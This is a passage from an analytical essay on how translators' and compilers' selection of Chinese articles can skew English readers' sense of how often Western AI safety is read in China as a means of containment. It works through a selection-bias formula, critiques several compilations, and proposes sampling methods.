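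Two of these lists, ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* from about September 2025 and *Around the Horn (26th episode)* from the summer of 2026, together summarize 20 articles. None of the summaries contains a claim about the motives behind Western AI safety. But only one of the articles is about AI safety in the usual English sense. It covers a set of tests of AI agents by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). One article on the subject is much too few to show anything about Chinese opinion.

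Two other articles on the 2026 list express suspicion of American companies. In one, headlined "American AI can no longer hide its ultimate ambition", Li Ruixiang of Xiamen University argues that the companies have become almost sovereign powers. The other is about code that Anthropic hid in its programming tool to identify Chinese users. The company said the code was a defence against distillation. Neither summary presents AI safety as a pretext for holding China back.

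The vote could favour provocative articles. Two readers posted their choices under the 2026 list, and both put Li's article in their top two, though most votes may have come by email. In another vote, readers chose a much drier piece, the announcement behind ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The announcement contained few details, so Ding filled the issue with a CAICT research report, which he summarised after reading only half of its 40 pages. He also corrected an earlier issue in which he had wrongly said that CAICT's safety tests were becoming narrower. He had previously summarised CAICT's work on the same subject in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. People who know Chinese thinking about AI safety only from these two issues would think it consisted of engineers testing models.

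### How much selection can change a share

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 Chinese articles on Western AI safety interpret it as a means of containing China. Translators who prefer controversial articles translate half of those 100 but only a tenth of the other 900. English readers then see 50 articles with the containment interpretation and 90 without it, so its share appears to be about 36% instead of 10%.

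Translators looking for common ground might do the reverse. If they translate 2% of the articles with a containment reading and 10% of the rest, English readers see two of the first kind and 90 of the second, so the containment share is about 2%. Either way of selecting articles could skew the share even if every translation were perfect.

The general formula is:

observed share = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

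Here p is the true share, and s is how many times as likely translators are to choose a text with a containment reading as one without. The value of s is 5 in the first case and 1/5 in the second. Translating ten times as many articles by the same rule would leave the error just as large.

| True share | Observed share if s = 1/5 | Observed share if s = 1 | Observed share if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
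| 5% | 1% | 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 8% | 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 17% | 50% | 83% |

A researcher who finds the containment view in about a fifth of the translated texts cannot tell whether it is marginal in China or held by half the writers. An observed share of 20% implies a true share of about 5% if texts with this view are five times as likely as others to be translated, and about 56% if they are one-fifth as likely.

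Finding no containment readings among translated texts also proves little. If 10% of all texts contained such a reading and translators were equally likely to choose any text, 20 independently chosen translations would include no containment readings about 12% of the time. If translators were one-fifth as likely to choose a text with a containment reading as one without (s = 1/5), this would happen about 64% of the time.

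Nobody has measured s for any of these channels. It is probably below 1 for a newsletter about Chinese safety work and above 1 for news agencies, which had much more reason to report the phrase "Cold War playbook" than a sober article about testing models.

Selection effects also multiply when one author relies on another's choices. If s is 1/5 for a newsletter and 1/2 for a report writer who draws on it, the combined s is 1/10, and a true share of 10% becomes about 1% in the report.

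### Three compilations

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by American and Chinese experts and officials. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), then used the results to find further search terms, such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They prioritized officials and scholars at institutions that advise the government. If a statement already had an English translation, they used it.

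Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and said they were not trying to describe debates about how likely or plausible such risks were. A Chinese scholar's statement that the risks were an American invention would not have met their criteria. Their paper can therefore show that concern exists in China, but not how common concern or doubt is. They warn that their method was subjective and not comprehensive.

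The paper quotes Chinese sources 12 times, and none of the quotations contains a claim about motives. Seven come from two documents: three from a set of TC260 requirements for generative AI and four from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative also opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI. Wasil and Durgin did not quote that passage, though it was relevant to their section on international cooperation.

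MIRI was more open about looking for signs that China wants to coordinate on AI. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* had 11 entries in April 2026. In an update on 13 October, MIRI added Xi's July speech, TC260's new framework and the panel with Bernie Sanders, and removed an Economist article about Xi's view of AI risk, bringing the total to 13.

Chinese state newspapers had attacked Amodei's essay a month before the update, but the memo does not mention these attacks. The omission is reasonable in an advocate's collection of the best evidence for negotiations. The entries also rely heavily on a few people, including Zeng Yi, who appears in four.

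Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024 and analysed them in the original languages. Researchers went through each document line by line and recorded which risks and governance methods it discussed. They judged that the US and Chinese documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy.

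Siddiqui and colleagues excluded think tank reports and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Excluding the declarations reduced the problem of diplomatic messaging, but the remaining documents were mostly regulations, standards and company papers. A regulation on recommendation algorithms, for example, would not discuss Anthropic's motives. The coding categories covered risks and governance, so the coders could not have recorded suspicion of foreigners' sincerity even if they had found it.

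Siddiqui and colleagues also report no formal measure of agreement between coders. They relied on team reviews and an editor's spot checks, and two authors judged each case of overlap independently before settling disagreements. The American material is out of date because Trump revoked the executive order on AI that supplied much of it. The study is still good evidence that the two countries' rules address many of the same problems, which can happen even if neither government trusts the other.

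The three compilations are not independent of the translation channels or of one another. Siddiqui and colleagues, who include Ding of ChinAI, took some of their Chinese government documents from Concordia's 2023 report. MIRI cites both DigiChina and Concordia. Gabriel Wagner, who writes much of Concordia's newsletter, helped compile the reading list with Saad Siddiqui. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but if several reports quote the same concerned Chinese scientists, that may show only that their authors read the same newsletters.

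Reports about a specific dispute tend to select commentary differently. Two American publications examined the Chinese reaction to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. One of them, the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, concludes that Chinese commentary shows how the political apparatus wants to present the dispute at home, and that making American AI governance look chaotic suits China.

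ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translates a commentator who comes close to rejecting the claim that Western AI safety is motivated by containing China. The commentator says that Anthropic has taken part in America's story of technological competition with China, but that Amodei's basic concern is the danger of powerful AI in anyone's hands. Someone searching only for accusations, or only for Chinese scientists who fear AI, would have missed this commentary.

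A report's author can also exaggerate Chinese hostility. Wagner and colleagues criticise a 2022 CSET report that implied China wanted advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. They think a closer reading of the policies it quoted suggests a more commercial aim, which was to win Chinese companies a larger share of new markets.

### The China Media Project's objection

In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety differ fundamentally. He thought Sheehan, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark of Anthropic were too ready to see them converging.

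His main example is a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Singer took it as evidence that developers in both countries agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. Colville compared the pledge with standards that the internet regulator, the CAC, released a few months later. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to these standards, which require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, update them monthly and guard against 31 main risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values".

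Colville also looked at a set of sample questions written partly by a body that helped draft the standards. The questions present promoting human rights as a possible threat to state power. He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

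Colville makes a strong case that Chinese companies must treat political control as part of *anquan*. The standards are better evidence of this than his chatbot tests, since he tried only three models and the sample questions were not part of the standards. But a company can censor its model and also test whether it helps people make weapons. Colville says that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and he supports dialogue about catastrophic risks.

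The TC260 requirements that Wasil and Durgin quote show how both sides can be right. In one passage TC260 tells companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In others it tells them to prevent content that violates socialist values and to suspend users who repeatedly ask for forbidden material. A researcher could quote the first passage as evidence of convergence or the others as evidence of divergence.

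None of this shows that Chinese commentators think Western AI safety is a means of containing China, since a person's view of censorship does not determine whether they believe American scientists really fear runaway AI. Colville's argument is a reason to check what *anquan* means in each favourable quotation.

### Better ways to choose

Experienced translators openly acknowledge these problems. Jude Blanchette, then a co-director of Interpret: China, called the choice of what to translate "very subjective" at a panel discussion in Washington, transcribed in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Understanding China's Establishment*. He said that people sometimes dig up a single document because it supports their story about China. He compared this to a Martian watching one minute of an American talk show and drawing conclusions about the whole country.

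David Ownby, a historian who translates Chinese intellectuals, keeps returning to the same publications. He advises reading five texts on a subject before deciding what one of them means. An author's job also affects how he writes. Ownby found that Yuan Peng, a specialist on the United States, wrote elegantly about foreign policy but almost incomprehensibly about national security when writing as the head of his institute.

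Nadège Rolland, another panellist, looks for "nuggets", her term for revealing texts not written for foreigners. Nuggets can show that an opinion exists, but not that it is common. To gauge the wider debate, she reads 50 to 100 papers and notes which themes recur. Greer's centre also reads dozens of essays on a topic before translating the five to eight that seem most representative.

Reading widely and then choosing representative essays is much better than translating the first striking article, but outsiders still have to trust that the chosen essays are representative. Rolland and Greer could solve this by publishing the full list of what they read, with a line on what each text argues. Other researchers could then check whether the chosen essays were typical, and the list would take little extra work.

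To measure how common the containment reading is, a researcher should write down the sampling frame before reading any articles. The frame could be every article about a foreign AI safety proposal published in 2026 by a fixed list of Chinese newspapers, journals and technology sites. The search terms should describe the proposals, not the expected reaction, because searching for "existential risk" favours writers who take the danger seriously and searching for "Cold War" favours those who accuse the West of containment. If the search returns too many articles, the researcher can draw a random sample from each group of outlets.

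Machine translation makes it easy to do a first sort of the texts, but Wagner and colleagues warn that it is imperfect. Someone who reads Chinese should check every text that might present Western AI safety as a means of containing China, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the first sort missed.

Editors could also publish what they reject. Sinification's *August 2025 Digest* (2025) lists articles that "narrowly missed inclusion" in the main newsletter, but not those that des Garets Geddes never considered. Ding's lists are better for studying selection. If each of his 26 lists had ten articles, readers have picked about 26 out of 260. A researcher could classify all 260 and see whether the chosen articles were more suspicious of the West than the rest. This would measure the effect of the readers' vote, but not of Ding's choice of ten articles for each list.

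To measure both effects, the researcher needs a random sample of Chinese texts to compare with the translations. Suppose the containment reading appears in 40 of 400 randomly chosen articles and in 25 of 100 translated articles on the same subject and from the same period. The ratio of articles with the reading to articles without it is 40 to 360, or 1 to 9, in the random sample and 25 to 75, or 1 to 3, among the translations. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives an s of 3. The estimate would be rough, because with a sample of 400, the true share of articles with the reading could easily be anywhere from 7% to 13%.

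The comparison has to use the same rules for both sets of texts, and the search could follow Duff's. Saving the articles on the day they appear would also help, because censors or nervous editors may delete some of them, and even a random sample taken months later would miss those.
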